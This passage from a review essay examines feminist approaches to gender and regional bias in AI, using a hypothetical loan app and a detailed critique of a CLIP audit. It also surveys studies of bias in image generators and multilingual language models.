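Parity also has more than one definition. One, which researchers call equal opportunity, requires the model to approve the same share of the men and women who would repay. Suppose 400 male applicants and 240 female applicants would repay, and the lender approves only people from these two groups. If it approves 300 of the men (75 percent) and 150 of the women (62.5 percent), its decisions fail this test even though they pass the other parity test. The example assumes that women are better at repaying, which is realistic because many studies of microfinance have found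 that women have high repayment rates. Equal opportunity also covers only the people who applied.

### Intersectionality and the problem of recording caste

A researcher who takes an intersectional approach would divide the applicants further. If the town is in India, 200 of the male applicants and 100 of the female applicants might be Dalits. Suppose the model approves these shares:

| | Men | Women |
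|---|---|---|
| Dalit applicants | 40% (80 of 200) | 20% (20 of 100) |
| Other applicants | 55% (220 of 400) | 65% (130 of 200) |

The totals are still 300 men and 150 women, so the overall rates are equal. But being Dalit lowers a man's chance of approval by 15 percentage points and a woman's by 45. A check by caste alone would show a gap of 25 points but not that most of it falls on women.

The best-known AI study of this kind is American. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs and, as Mandal and colleagues recount, found that they were most accurate for lighter-skinned men and least accurate for darker-skinned women. Intersectionality itself comes from Black feminists in the United States, and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named it in 1989. Schelenz (2025), in *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence*, values it because it directs attention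 to institutions rather than to prejudiced individuals. But she finds that work in this tradition mostly concentrates on gender, race and class, and pays less attention to religion and language. An Indian feminist essay, *Is Feminism about Women*, raises a more basic objection, that feminists outside the North have to deal with intersectionality as one more Northern concept presented as universal.

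The lender would also have to know who is Dalit, and a lender that knows this can discriminate more easily. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, call this the "paradox of exposure", in which the people who would gain most from being counted are also in most danger from it. An outside auditor could hold the caste data instead, though borrowers would have to trust the auditor.

### Decolonial AI

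Intersectional researchers usually compare groups within a country, but Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, focus more on relations between countries. They use "coloniality" to mean the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and they describe technology companies as "metropoles", centres of power whose users live on the periphery. They look for these patterns in automated decisions, data labelling, the testing of unfinished systems, national AI policies and international development projects.

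Mohamed and colleagues' clearest example is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain, where it was based. They say the firm meant to use the tools later in American and British elections, though its best-known American campaign, in 2016, came before the Kenyan vote. They call such testing "ethics dumping", the export of practices that would be unacceptable or illegal at home.

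In the loan town, they would probably ask who owns the lender, whether the app would be legal in the owner's country, and where the phone data go. If a foreign company uses the town's records to improve a product it sells elsewhere, the townspeople contribute to that product whether or not they get loans, and equal approval rates don't change that.

It is harder to show that colonial history explains such a case. A company looking for weak regulation would choose a country that has it, whatever the country's past, so a researcher has to show that colonial rule helps explain why regulation there is weak. Mohamed and colleagues also include a police surveillance project in New Orleans, which is connected to American slavery and racism rather than to rule by a foreign power. They acknowledge the danger of reducing everything to "West and the rest", and recommend combining decolonial theory with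 economic and historical work.

Several of their examples involve women, but none of the five areas they examine is defined by gender. Latin American feminists had already studied how gender and colonialism are connected. The Argentine philosopher María Lugones argued that European colonisers imposed their own division between men and women on the societies they ruled, and so helped create the gender order that researchers now measure. If she is right, forms that offer only "male" and "female" also have a colonial history.

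### Data feminism and work from Africa and Latin America

Klein and D'Ignazio come closest to combining these concerns. Their 2020 book *Data Feminism* set out seven principles for data science, including examining power, considering the context of data and making labour visible. In 2024 they applied the principles to AI and proposed two more, on the environment and consent. They say they draw mainly on Black feminism in the United States, but their discussion of labour covers low-paid data work in the Global South, and they cite feminist organisations such as Coding Rights in Brazil, Data Género in Argentina and Pollicy in Uganda.

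Their best example of a different way of working comes from the Americas. D'Ignazio and activists in several countries designed a program that finds news reports of feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender. The activists, who already collected these reports by hand, refused to automate the work completely because no single definition of feminicide fits every case and because they see reading about each woman as a way of honouring her. A developer working alone would probably have aimed for full automation. According to Klein and D'Ignazio, human rights groups around the world now use the program.

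The University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025) summarises a webinar in which the African feminists Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa argued that discussions of AI treat Africa as a place where harm happens, and seldom as a source of ideas. They presented African feminism as a method for questioning what technology is for, and declined to offer a ready-made alternative. In the loan town, someone using their approach might first look at how women already borrow and save, perhaps in a savings group, and then ask whether they need a phone-based score at all.

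Consulting people doesn't guarantee a good result. *Rebuilding Trust* (Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues, 2021), written for the group Queer in AI, notes that early information technology projects in rural India worsened caste and gender inequalities even though their designers used participatory methods. If only the better-off women attend the consultations, for example, the design will suit them.

### What transnational feminism adds

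A transnational feminist would first compare women in similar circumstances, such as women who share phones in the Indian town and in a Kenyan town where the same lender works. She would then ask what connects their situations and what differs. The lender's investors may demand the same rapid growth in both countries, but women may share phones in one because a tax on imported handsets keeps them expensive, and in the other because husbands control the phone. She would also ask who controls the money after a loan is approved, because a woman who has to hand it to a relative owes the debt but gains little from the loan.

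| Approach | Main comparison | Extra evidence needed | A remedy it might suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Men and women who apply | None beyond the lender's decisions and repayment records | Adjust the model's scores |
| Intersectionality | Dalit women, Dalit men and other applicants | Caste, religion and class | Change the data or rules that penalise Dalit women |
| Decolonial AI | The lender's home country and the borrowers' | Ownership, contracts and data laws | Give the borrowers' country more control |
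| Transnational feminism | Women in similar circumstances in several countries | Phone prices, household control and the terms of investment | Act on whichever link excludes them |

Almost every question that a transnational feminist would ask about the loan app also appears in intersectional, decolonial or data feminist research. Intersectional and transnational researchers would both refuse to treat women as a single group, and decolonial researchers also trace companies and profits across borders. Data feminists and decolonial writers are both interested in labour.

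She mainly adds a way of designing the study. *Scaling Intersectionality* criticises most intersectional research for stopping at national borders, although more than 200 million people live outside the country where they were born. A comparison of castes within India can't show what the lender does in Kenya, and a comparison of India with Kenya can hide the difference between a housewife and her maid. Comparing similar women in both countries avoids both problems. Patil (2013), in *From Patriarchy to Intersectionality*, adds a historical reason to look beyond borders, arguing that many forms of male domination that scholars treat as domestic have long transnational histories. If so, a researcher who attributes a husband's control of the phone to "local culture" may have overlooked its transnational history.

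*Scaling Intersectionality* proposes extending intersectional analysis across borders. Once researchers do this, their approach seems hard to tell apart from transnational feminism, and the name matters less than whether anyone carries out such studies. Transnational feminism also supplies no new measure of bias. The researcher in the example would still need approval rates from the same records as everyone else.

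Academic work under this name has so far been mostly theory, interviews and commentary. In *Ruptures, Resistance, Reclamation* (2025), Cheema, Fellows and Smith introduce a special issue of the Canadian journal *Atlantis* on transnational feminism in a digital age. They argue that the digital divide exists within countries as well as between them, and that poor women and children in the South bear much of the burden of AI through data labelling and mining. One of the issue's four research articles concerns language models. The philosopher Nicole Ramsoomair argues in it that the models favour majority views and reduce the disagreements that help people notice gaps in their own knowledge. Her prediction is plausible, but neither she nor the other contributors test it by measuring a model's output.

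### The proposed chain from inequality to bias

The theory's most testable contribution is an account of how inequality between and within countries could become bias in a model. Mandal and colleagues, who use transnational feminism by name, suggest part of it, and only as something that "may" be happening. With the theory's claims about access and labour added, it becomes a chain of five hypotheses:

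1. **Unequal access.** More women than men are offline, especially in poorer countries.
2. **Unequal content.** People who are offline write little of the web and post few of its photographs, so others produce most of what it contains about them.
3. **Skewed training data and labels.** Developers collect what is online, filter it by their own standards and pay people to label it under instructions that may not suit the place it came from.
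4. **Biased output.** The model reproduces the skew, or exaggerates it. If 70 percent of the nurses in its training text are women and it always picks the likeliest word, all of its nurses will be women.
5. **Effects on people.** The output causes representational harm, allocative harm or both.

The last hypothesis may feed back into the first, because a woman who can't get a loan may not be able to buy a phone. Each hypothesis needs its own evidence, and all five together are less certain than any one of them. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three.

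Some harm also bypasses most of the chain. In the loan town, unequal access leaves women with half as many loans even though the model approves men and women at the same rate. AI can also affect people who are offline. IT for Change's *Feminist Frames for a Brave New Digitality* (2020) describes how cameras, sensors and automated decision systems collect data on wage workers who have little choice.

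The weakest point is probably the step from access to content. Mandal and colleagues suggest that inequality in a region affects how its web pages depict women, and so what CLIP learned. But they also say that CLIP's training data came mainly from the English-language internet. If so, much of what it learned about women in South Asia may have come from people elsewhere. The two explanations call for different remedies. If South Asian web pages are the source of the bias, greater equality in the region should eventually reduce it. If English-speaking outsiders are the source, the model would still repeat what they had written even if South Asian women reached full equality with men. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by training otherwise identical models on text and pictures from different places and comparing the results.

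## An audit of the image-text model CLIP by region

Mandal and colleagues are among the few researchers who have measured an AI system's output from an explicitly transnational feminist perspective. In 2023 they audited the image-text model CLIP to find out whether it links women and men with different words depending on where a photograph comes from, and whether the differences correspond to real gender inequality. CLIP is old now, but it still matters because developers used it in image generators such as Stable Diffusion and researchers still use it to score the pictures that newer models produce.

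### 1,260 photographs and thirty English words

Mandal and colleagues divided the world into nine regions and used Google Image Search to collect photographs from each. They translated "man" and "woman" into one language per region and searched through a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country. For South Asia, for example, they searched in Hindi with the VPN set to India. For Sub-Saharan Africa, they searched in Swahili with it set to Kenya and South Africa. They ran each search in a new private browser window so earlier searches did not affect the results. They saved 70 photographs for each word in each region, or 1,260 in all.

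They then compared the pictures with thirty English words in three sets:

- **Character:** five positive words (trustworthy, educated, smart, confident, achiever) and five negative ones (criminal, terrorist, gangster, drug addict, fraud).
- **Adjectives:** five associated with men (honorable, dissolute, arrogant, heroic, boyish) and five with women (romantic, submissive, elegant, caring, delicate).
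- **Occupations:** five male-dominated (carpenter, mechanic, mason, architect, mathematician) and five female-dominated (midwife, librarian, housekeeper, dancer, teacher).

They put "An image of" before each word, computed the cosine similarity between that phrase and each photograph, and averaged the results for each region and sex. They then added up the averages for each group of five words. A typical average was about 0.19, so most totals were slightly below 1.

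They summarised the totals with two formulas. The trend is the total for the positive words minus the total for the negative ones:

trend = ΣP − ΣN

The gender difference is the gap between the totals for men and for women over all ten words in a set, ignoring which is larger:

gender difference = |ΣM − ΣW|

For West Asia and North Africa, photographs of women scored 0.96 on the positive words and 1.00 on the negative ones, so their trend is −0.04. Photographs of men scored 0.90 and 0.98. The totals are 1.96 for women and 1.88 for men, a gender difference of 0.08.

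### Negative words and the hijab

The trend was zero for women from Europe, North America and East Asia, and between −0.04 and −0.05 for women from Southeast Asia, Sub-Saharan Africa, and West Asia and North Africa. In every region, photographs of men scored as badly as photographs of women or worse. On this measure, the region a woman's picture came from mattered more than her gender.

Much of the regional gap comes from a single word. The similarity to "terrorist" was 0.242 for women from West Asia and North Africa and 0.234 for women from Southeast Asia, against 0.194 for women from Western Europe. The appendix gives the score for each character word, and there the trend for women from West Asia and North Africa comes to −0.066. If their "terrorist" score were the same as the Western European one, their trend would be −0.018, close to the −0.022 for Western European women. (These figures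 differ from the −0.04 and 0.00 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

Islam is the main religion in both of the regions with high "terrorist" scores, so Mandal and colleagues examined whether religious clothing affected the score. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affect a model's score. They gave CLIP a picture of two women from West Asia and North Africa, one of them in a hijab, with the question "Who is the terrorist?" The heat map was stronger over the woman in the hijab. They conclude that CLIP is more likely to associate women who wear a hijab with the label "terrorist".

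The conclusion that CLIP associates headscarves with terrorism is plausible, and such an association would be a serious representational harm. Mohanty criticised scholars for giving the veil one meaning everywhere, and CLIP seems to have learned a single, much worse meaning. But the published example is one picture of two women who probably differ in more than their clothing. The question is also worded as if one of them is a terrorist, and a heat map will highlight something even when no answer is right. A better test would compare scores for many women, each photographed with and without a headscarf.

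The other two sets of words produced familiar stereotypes. Pictures of women from East and Southeast Asia were closest to "caring", "elegant" and "delicate". Mandal and colleagues suggest this may reflect a Western belief that Asian women are more feminine. Pictures of women from Europe and North America were less similar to "midwife" and more similar to "architect" than pictures of other women were.

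### What "gender difference" measures

The study's main claim is that CLIP's gender bias is worst for regions of the global South. This claim relies on the gender difference, which measures stereotyping poorly because it adds the scores for masculine and feminine words together. If photographs of men scored 1.00 on masculine adjectives and 0.80 on feminine ones, and photographs of women scored the reverse, the stereotyping would be extreme, but both totals would be 1.80 and the gender difference would be zero.

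The formula also does not show the direction of the gap. For adjectives, the gender difference is 0.10 both in South Asia and in West Asia and North Africa. But in South Asia, pictures of men were closer to the ten adjectives overall (1.87 against 1.77 for women), while in West Asia and North Africa, pictures of women were closer (1.92 against 1.82 for men).

A more suitable measure is available from the same data. It asks how much more CLIP prefers masculine words to feminine ones for men than it does for women:

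stereotype contrast = (men's masculine − men's feminine) − (women's masculine − women's feminine)

For North American adjectives, the contrast is (1.00 − 0.96) − (0.94 − 1.00) = 0.10. A contrast of zero means the preference is the same for both sexes, and a positive contrast means it follows the stereotype.

| Region | Gender difference, adjectives | Stereotype contrast, adjectives | Gender difference, occupations | Stereotype contrast, occupations |
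|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Western Europe | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| East Asia | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Southeast Asia | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Latin America | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| West Asia and North Africa | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
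| South Asia | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For adjectives, North America has no gender difference but the strongest stereotyping, while South Asia has one of the largest gender differences and no stereotyping. For occupations, North America, South Asia, Latin America, and West Asia and North Africa are roughly level.

The published totals are rounded to two decimal places, so each could be off by up to 0.005 and a contrast by up to 0.02. The gap between 0.10 and 0.00 is too large for rounding to explain, but the contrasts of 0.13 to 0.16 are effectively tied.

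The totals also appear to have been capped at 1, although a sum of five similarities has no such limit. Of the 108 totals in the main results, 19 are exactly 1.00 and none is higher. The appendix scores for women from West Asia and North Africa on the negative words add up to 1.024, but the main results give the total as 1.00. If the totals were capped, the occupation contrasts are unreliable, because 12 of the 36 occupation totals are at the cap. A cap could only have lowered the North American contrast for adjectives, which is 0.10.

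### The correlations with gender inequality

Mandal and colleagues plotted each region's gender difference against the 2022 Global Gender Gap Index. The correlations were −0.62 for the character words, −0.84 for adjectives and −0.78 for occupations. Negative values mean that the gender difference tended to be larger in regions where women and men were less equal.

The p-values printed beside them are too low. A p-value is the chance of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two things were unrelated. It depends on the number of points, here nine, through the statistic

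t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For r = −0.62 this gives t = −2.09 and a p-value of about 0.075, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The paper reports 0.007. Its p-value for occupations is also about ten times too small, so a misplaced decimal point may explain both.

The paper also doesn't explain where the scores for two of the nine points came from. It says the scores are those of the countries the searches were run from, averaged where there were two. But neither Hong Kong, which stands for East Asia, nor Russia, which stands for Eastern Europe, is among the 146 countries that the World Economic Forum (2022) ranked. The World Economic Forum lists Russia among the countries that the 2022 edition did not cover.

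| Region | Language | Searched from (2022 rank) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | English | United Kingdom (22) | 0.780 |
| North America | English | United States (27) | 0.769 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Swahili | Kenya (57), South Africa (20) | 0.756 |
| Latin America | Spanish | Mexico (31), Colombia (75) | 0.737 |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesian | Indonesia (92) | 0.697 |
| West Asia and North Africa | Arabic | Egypt (129), United Arab Emirates (68) | 0.676 |
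| South Asia | Hindi | India (135) | 0.629 |
| East Asia | Mandarin | Hong Kong | None |
| Eastern Europe | Russian | Russia | None |

Some of the paper's statements about the index are wrong for these countries. It names East Asia among the regions with the highest scores, but China, the obvious substitute for Hong Kong, ranked 102nd with a score of 0.682. It describes Sub-Saharan Africa as low in the index, which is true of the region as a whole, but Kenya and South Africa have a higher average score than Mexico and Colombia.

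Dropping the two regions without scores leaves the correlations almost unchanged, though with seven points they are less certain:

| Words | Published r | Printed p | Correct p for nine regions | r for seven regions | p for seven regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | −0.62 | 0.007 | 0.075 | −0.63 | 0.13 |
| Adjectives | −0.84 | 0.003 | 0.005 | −0.85 | 0.02 |
| Occupations | −0.78 | 0.0012 | 0.013 | −0.79 | 0.03 |

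The correlations for adjectives and occupations therefore hold. They strengthen to about −0.92 and −0.95 if the World Economic Forum's regional averages replace the scores of individual countries.

When the stereotype contrast replaces the gender difference, the correlation for the same seven regions is about +0.40 for adjectives and −0.26 for occupations, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The audit shows that in less equal regions, the pictures of women and men differ more in their overall closeness to a mixed list of English words, but not that CLIP stereotypes women from those regions more. The difference might come from CLIP or from the photographs. If Google shows studio portraits of men and outdoor scenes with women in one country, and similar portraits of both in another, the totals could differ for reasons that have little to do with gender roles.

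### Can one country stand for a region?

Rwanda ranked sixth in the 2022 index with a score of 0.811, while the neighboring Democratic Republic of Congo ranked 144th with 0.575. That gap of 0.236 within one region is larger than the gap of 0.145 between the averages for North America and South Asia, the highest- and lowest-scoring regions. Southeast Asia also varies widely, with the Philippines in 19th place and Myanmar in 106th. A researcher who searched from Manila instead of Jakarta would have represented Southeast Asia with a more equal country and, since most Filipinos are Catholic, probably found fewer pictures of women in headscarves.

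Averaging two countries' scores doesn't help much, since the average of Egypt's 0.635 and the United Arab Emirates' 0.716 describes neither country. The languages also match the places only roughly, as few South Africans speak Swahili and most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese. A search in one national language can't reflect differences of class, caste or religion among the women who speak it.

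Newer work confirms that image models can produce different results for a country than for its region. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 image generators for faces from 14 racial, ethnic and national groups and scored them for attractiveness with software trained on human ratings. They treat the scores as a record of social standards, since beauty has no true value to measure. Faces from prompts for Nigerians scored lower than faces from prompts for Black people, Indians scored lower than South Asians, and Mexicans lower than Hispanic or Latino people, but Koreans scored higher than East Asians on both main measures. Testing only "South Asian" would therefore underestimate the penalty for "Indian", and testing only "Korean" would give too favourable a result for East Asia.

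Even countries are too large a unit for some purposes. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, asked three people from Germany, India and China to match generated pictures with nationalities, and the three agreed only moderately. Holtermann and colleagues attribute this partly to using countries to represent cultures, which don't follow national borders.

A better regional audit would sample several countries per region, report each country separately, and check whether results are more similar within regions than between them. If they aren't, the region isn't a useful category for that model. This would take more work, but collecting pictures and computing similarities takes little work compared with most research on women's lives.

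### Does the audit meet the theory's demands?

Mandal and colleagues say that transnational feminism requires researchers to consider how people in different regions and cultures see and experience inequality. Their audit partly does this by looking beyond the United States, avoiding the racial categories of the US Census, and testing what people in different places might find when they search in their own language.

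All thirty words in the audit are English, and the twenty gendered ones come from lists in an earlier study of stereotypes by Garg and colleagues. Nobody asked women in Cairo or Nairobi which words would demean them, so the audit lacks the local evidence that transnational feminist theory requires for interpreting its results. "Delicate" may be an insult in one place and a compliment in another, and a list made in Kenya might have included words that an English-speaking researcher would never think of.

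The audit also treats the women of each region as one group, the habit Mohanty criticised most. It lists differences between regions without tracing what connects them, such as who took the photographs, who sold them and which company chose them for training. Mandal and colleagues offer an explanation involving such connections but don't test it. Their study is better described as a regional audit with a transnational feminist motive than as a full application of the theory.

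*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes how the people shown in images could set the standard for judging them. Researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere worked with three disability organisations, one for people with vision impairments in Kenya and two for people of short stature, one in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation had already collected 400 photographs, with descriptions, that showed its members as they wished to be represented. The researchers used some of the descriptions to generate pictures with three AI models, and a leader from each community rated the results from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained a separate scoring model for each community on its leader's ratings.

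The scores agreed with the communities' ratings significantly better than CLIPScore, a standard measure that uses CLIP to judge whether a picture fits its prompt. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments wanted an accurate picture of a braille display, but it also wanted to see blind students in school and at work, because many Kenyans think there is little point in educating them. A researcher working from a list of English adjectives would probably have missed this concern.

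This method, too, lets one person stand for many, because each community had one leader rate the pictures. The leaders consulted members first, but women in an organisation may not agree with the person who speaks for it. The study also concerns disability, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how women in several countries want AI to depict them.

### Newer image models

Researchers have adapted CLIP to other languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three of these versions in ten languages. They used the same portraits each time, so differences between languages can't come from the photographs, as they might in the regional audit. One test measured how unevenly a model linked women and men with a caption about criminals, on a scale where 1 means one sex scored twice as high as the other. The result for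 M-CLIP, one of the three versions, was 1.27 in Turkish and 0.07 in Xhosa. An AI model translated the captions and the researchers checked only a few, so some of this variation may be due to translation errors.

The detailed figures from Al Sahili and colleagues don't support their conclusion that every multilingual version had more gender bias than its English original. In English, NLLB-CLIP, a multilingual version, scored 0.07 for gender on the crime captions, lower than the original CLIP's 0.23. Their text gives NLLB-CLIP's gender score as 2.58, but the detailed results list that number as its score for race. Their finding that bias varies between languages is more reliable.

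Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, tested nearly every country, which avoided the problem of choosing representative ones. Alsudais asked OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro for pictures of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. People wore traditional clothing in 28 percent of the 2,060 pictures, but in 70 percent of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65 percent of those for South Asia. In 16 percent of the sports pictures, somebody wore clothes impractical for the sport. The newer Gemini model produced less traditional clothing than DALL-E 3 but more impractical sportswear.

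Clothing was more strongly associated with region (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the World Bank's national income groups (0.28). The study has only one picture per country, activity and model, so it provides little evidence about any single country. It also doesn't separate women from men.

Alsudais also found that CLIP gave slightly higher scores to pictures with traditional clothing, although the prompts didn't specify it. A developer who used CLIP to pick the best pictures, or an auditor who used it to judge them, would therefore tend to favour stereotypical ones.

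Part of the stereotyping happens before an image is generated, because commercial image generators often rewrite a user's prompt, usually without showing the result. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected rewritten prompts from two OpenAI systems and one Google system for 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room". They submitted each scene once in English with no country named, and again for 31 combinations of language and place. Rewritten prompts about the United States were the most similar to those with no country named. For other places, the systems repeatedly inserted the same few words: "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt, "desert" for Saudi Arabia, "snow" for Finland and "chalet" for Switzerland.

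To test whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten prompts to two image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves, mainly for four English-speaking contexts. Kangaroos became typical of the pictures of Australia only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models added bindis and dhotis even with the original prompts, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

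The systems reduced Swiss and Nordic places to a narrow vocabulary more than any others. Finland and Switzerland are rich and ranked 2nd and 13th in the 2022 gender gap index, so gender inequality can't explain how the systems treat them. Distance from an American default fits the results better. The stereotypes aren't equally harmful, because a model that associates a woman with terrorism could harm her far more than one that associates a Swiss woman with chalets. Urman and colleagues included few African or Latin American contexts, so their ranking may look different with more.

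The language of a prompt can affect the pictures a model makes, even when the meaning stays the same. Holtermann and colleagues tested seven image models with 171 nationalities and other cultural identities in 14 languages. For six of the models, there were at least two languages in which the pictures followed the language of the prompt more closely than the identity it named. With such a model, someone who asks in Hindi for a German woman may get a picture that looks Indian. This is another reason to be careful with an audit that uses only English words.

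None of these regional studies of image generators is mainly about gender. Alvero and colleagues come closer, because their prompts combined nationality with sex and occupation. The prompts never mentioned beauty, but 37 percent of the faces from prompts for women scored above the median professional fashion model, compared with 23 percent of all faces. Nigerian faces scored lowest on all three automated measures. In a hiring experiment with 570 American adults, participants who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces gave real candidates lower ratings and chose fewer of them for interviews. This is some evidence that a representational harm can lead to an allocative one, though only for American raters in a simulated task.

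Audits that focus on gender usually compare generated workers with real ones, and most use American statistics. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, found that four generations of Stable Diffusion showed women 20 to 46 percentage points less often than US workforce data would suggest. About 48 percent of American scientists are women, but 82 to 99 percent of the generated scientists were men. The gap depends partly on which workforce data the researcher uses. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that, for typically male jobs, image generators overrepresented men by 12 percentage points compared with US data and by 8 compared with global data. *BAFIS* (2026), which used English and German prompts, found no such exaggeration compared with German labour statistics, although several models still produced mostly men.

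## Tests of language models in local languages

Researchers who test language models in languages other than English face two problems that matter less with pictures. Most bias tests were first written in English, so they may contain the wrong stereotypes for another country. Grammar can also assign a gender to a person whose gender the researcher meant to leave open.

Researchers working in some languages have few earlier tests to build on. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers published up to the end of 2024 and counted 376 tests in single languages, including 30 in Chinese and 28 in Spanish. Swahili and Persian had fewer than five each and Hausa had none, although all three are among the 35 most widely spoken languages.

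### Why translated tests miss local stereotypes

Translating a test can only carry over the stereotypes already in the original. In 61 of the papers that Gamboa and colleagues reviewed, researchers adapted at least part of their test from an existing one. Careful translators change details that don't suit the new setting. For example, a Korean team replaced rugby with basketball, and a French team dropped sentences linking gay people with the colour pink because the stereotype made no sense in France.

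These edits remove stereotypes that don't fit the local culture but don't add the ones that are missing. Korean researchers who wrote their own test included pregnancy, marital status and family structure, which English tests had left out. If a model repeats a local stereotype that isn't on the translated list, the researcher will record a low bias score and may conclude that the model is fair in that language.

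The alternative is to ask people who speak the language, as one team did in workshops with women in rural India. This is slow, and Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues warn in *SeeGULL Multilingual* that collecting stereotypes in many languages requires broad knowledge of each society and can be prohibitively expensive.

*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) combined the two methods. Its dataset has 304 stereotypes from around the world, each translated into 16 languages, with people's judgements of whether it is a real stereotype in a given language and region. (One version of the abstract counts 20 regions and another 37.) The stereotypes concern gender and several other kinds of identity. In exploratory tests, models repeated stereotypes across languages, but much more strongly in some than in others.

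A model can pick up a stereotype in one language and repeat it in another. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) call this "stereotype leakage" in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*. Records of where a stereotype comes from help distinguish leakage from a local stereotype. A translated test can't make this distinction because it has no record of what local people believe.

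Who judges the results matters just as much. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 models wrote open-ended stories in ten languages, but all 247 people who rated the resulting associations were in the United Kingdom. Their ratings can't show what speakers of the other languages would find offensive.

### How grammar affects the score

A common test gives a model two versions of a sentence that differ only in gender and compares the probabilities it assigns to them. This doesn't work in Finnish or Turkish when the only difference is the pronoun, because each language has one pronoun for both sexes and the two versions are identical. In French, changing the gender can change other words too. "Women talk a lot" can become *Les femmes sont bavardes*, and the version about men is *Les hommes sont bavards*. Half the words differ, so a gap in probability might come from the adjective's ending. The French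 team reworded the sentence to avoid the adjective.

In Icelandic, the usual word for a nurse is grammatically masculine but applies to both sexes, so a model that uses it hasn't necessarily described a man. Swapping the gender in a sentence can also require other changes. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) gives the example "Working women can't be good mothers", where replacing "women" with "men" also means replacing "mothers" with "fathers". Removing such cases, and others with an unsuitable word order, left only 194 of the SHADES stereotypes usable in English and 158 in Chinese.

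Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) built *EuroGEST*, a test for gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. They began with 3,565 English sentences that represent 16 stereotypes, such as "I am emotional" for the belief that women are emotional. Translation software then produced masculine and feminine versions. In Slovak, for example, the adjective changes from *emotívny* to *emotívna*. Where the sentence stays the same for both sexes, they added "he said" and "she said", or "the man said" and "the woman said".

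Models often prefer the masculine version whatever the sentence is about, because masculine forms are more common in their training text. Rowe and colleagues therefore compared groups of sentences with each other. They calculated how strongly a model preferred the masculine version for sentences about masculine stereotypes (q_m) and for sentences about feminine ones (q_f), and divided one by the other:

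stereotype rate = q_m / q_f

Suppose a model scores 0.66 on the masculine sentences and 0.55 on the feminine ones, where 0.5 means no preference. It prefers the masculine version in both groups, so a simple count would suggest that it associates even "I am emotional" with men. But dividing the first score by the second gives 1.2, which shows that the model still follows the stereotype, since a ratio of 1 would mean that it doesn't.

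Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes tested appeared consistently across 24 models and all 30 languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models stereotyped more than smaller ones from the same family, and training models to follow instructions did not reliably reduce stereotyping.

The results agree across languages partly because every sentence came from the same English list. EuroGEST can show that a model repeats these 16 stereotypes in Greek, but it can't detect another stereotype that exists only in Greece. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their list may reflect English-speaking norms. They also warn against using it for countries outside Europe where a European language is spoken.

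A more recent test tries to avoid both translation and the problem with grammar. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) describes 12,000 test items based on Reddit posts that people wrote in English, Spanish, French or German. Each item has two blanks, arranged so that grammatical gender doesn't reveal the expected answer. However, the posts differ between languages, so a difference in the results may come from the posts.

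### A survey of who does what

*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people's opinions instead of a list of stereotypes. The team asked 695 adults who usually does various kinds of work in their country. Most of the team are affiliated with the World Bank. They don't use transnational feminism, but their study comes closer to meeting its demand for local evidence than the regional audit of CLIP did.

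The survey included 205 people in India, 260 in Kenya, 200 in Nigeria and only 30 in the United States, where good statistics already exist. Respondents answered in Facebook Messenger, in English or a local language (Hindi in India, Swahili in Kenya, and Hausa or Yoruba in Nigeria). The questions covered 12 occupations, such as engineer, secretary and market farmer, and ten household activities, such as shopping for groceries and caring for elderly relatives. Respondents rated each one on a scale from −2 ("almost always done by men") to +2 ("almost always done by women").

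People in all four countries saw caring for the elderly as women's work and engineering as men's. They disagreed more about service jobs. Americans thought of secretaries as women, but Indians thought of them as men. Hairdressing was strongly female in the American answers and close to neutral in the Indian ones. A researcher who judged an Indian model by American opinion would therefore misjudge it on both jobs.

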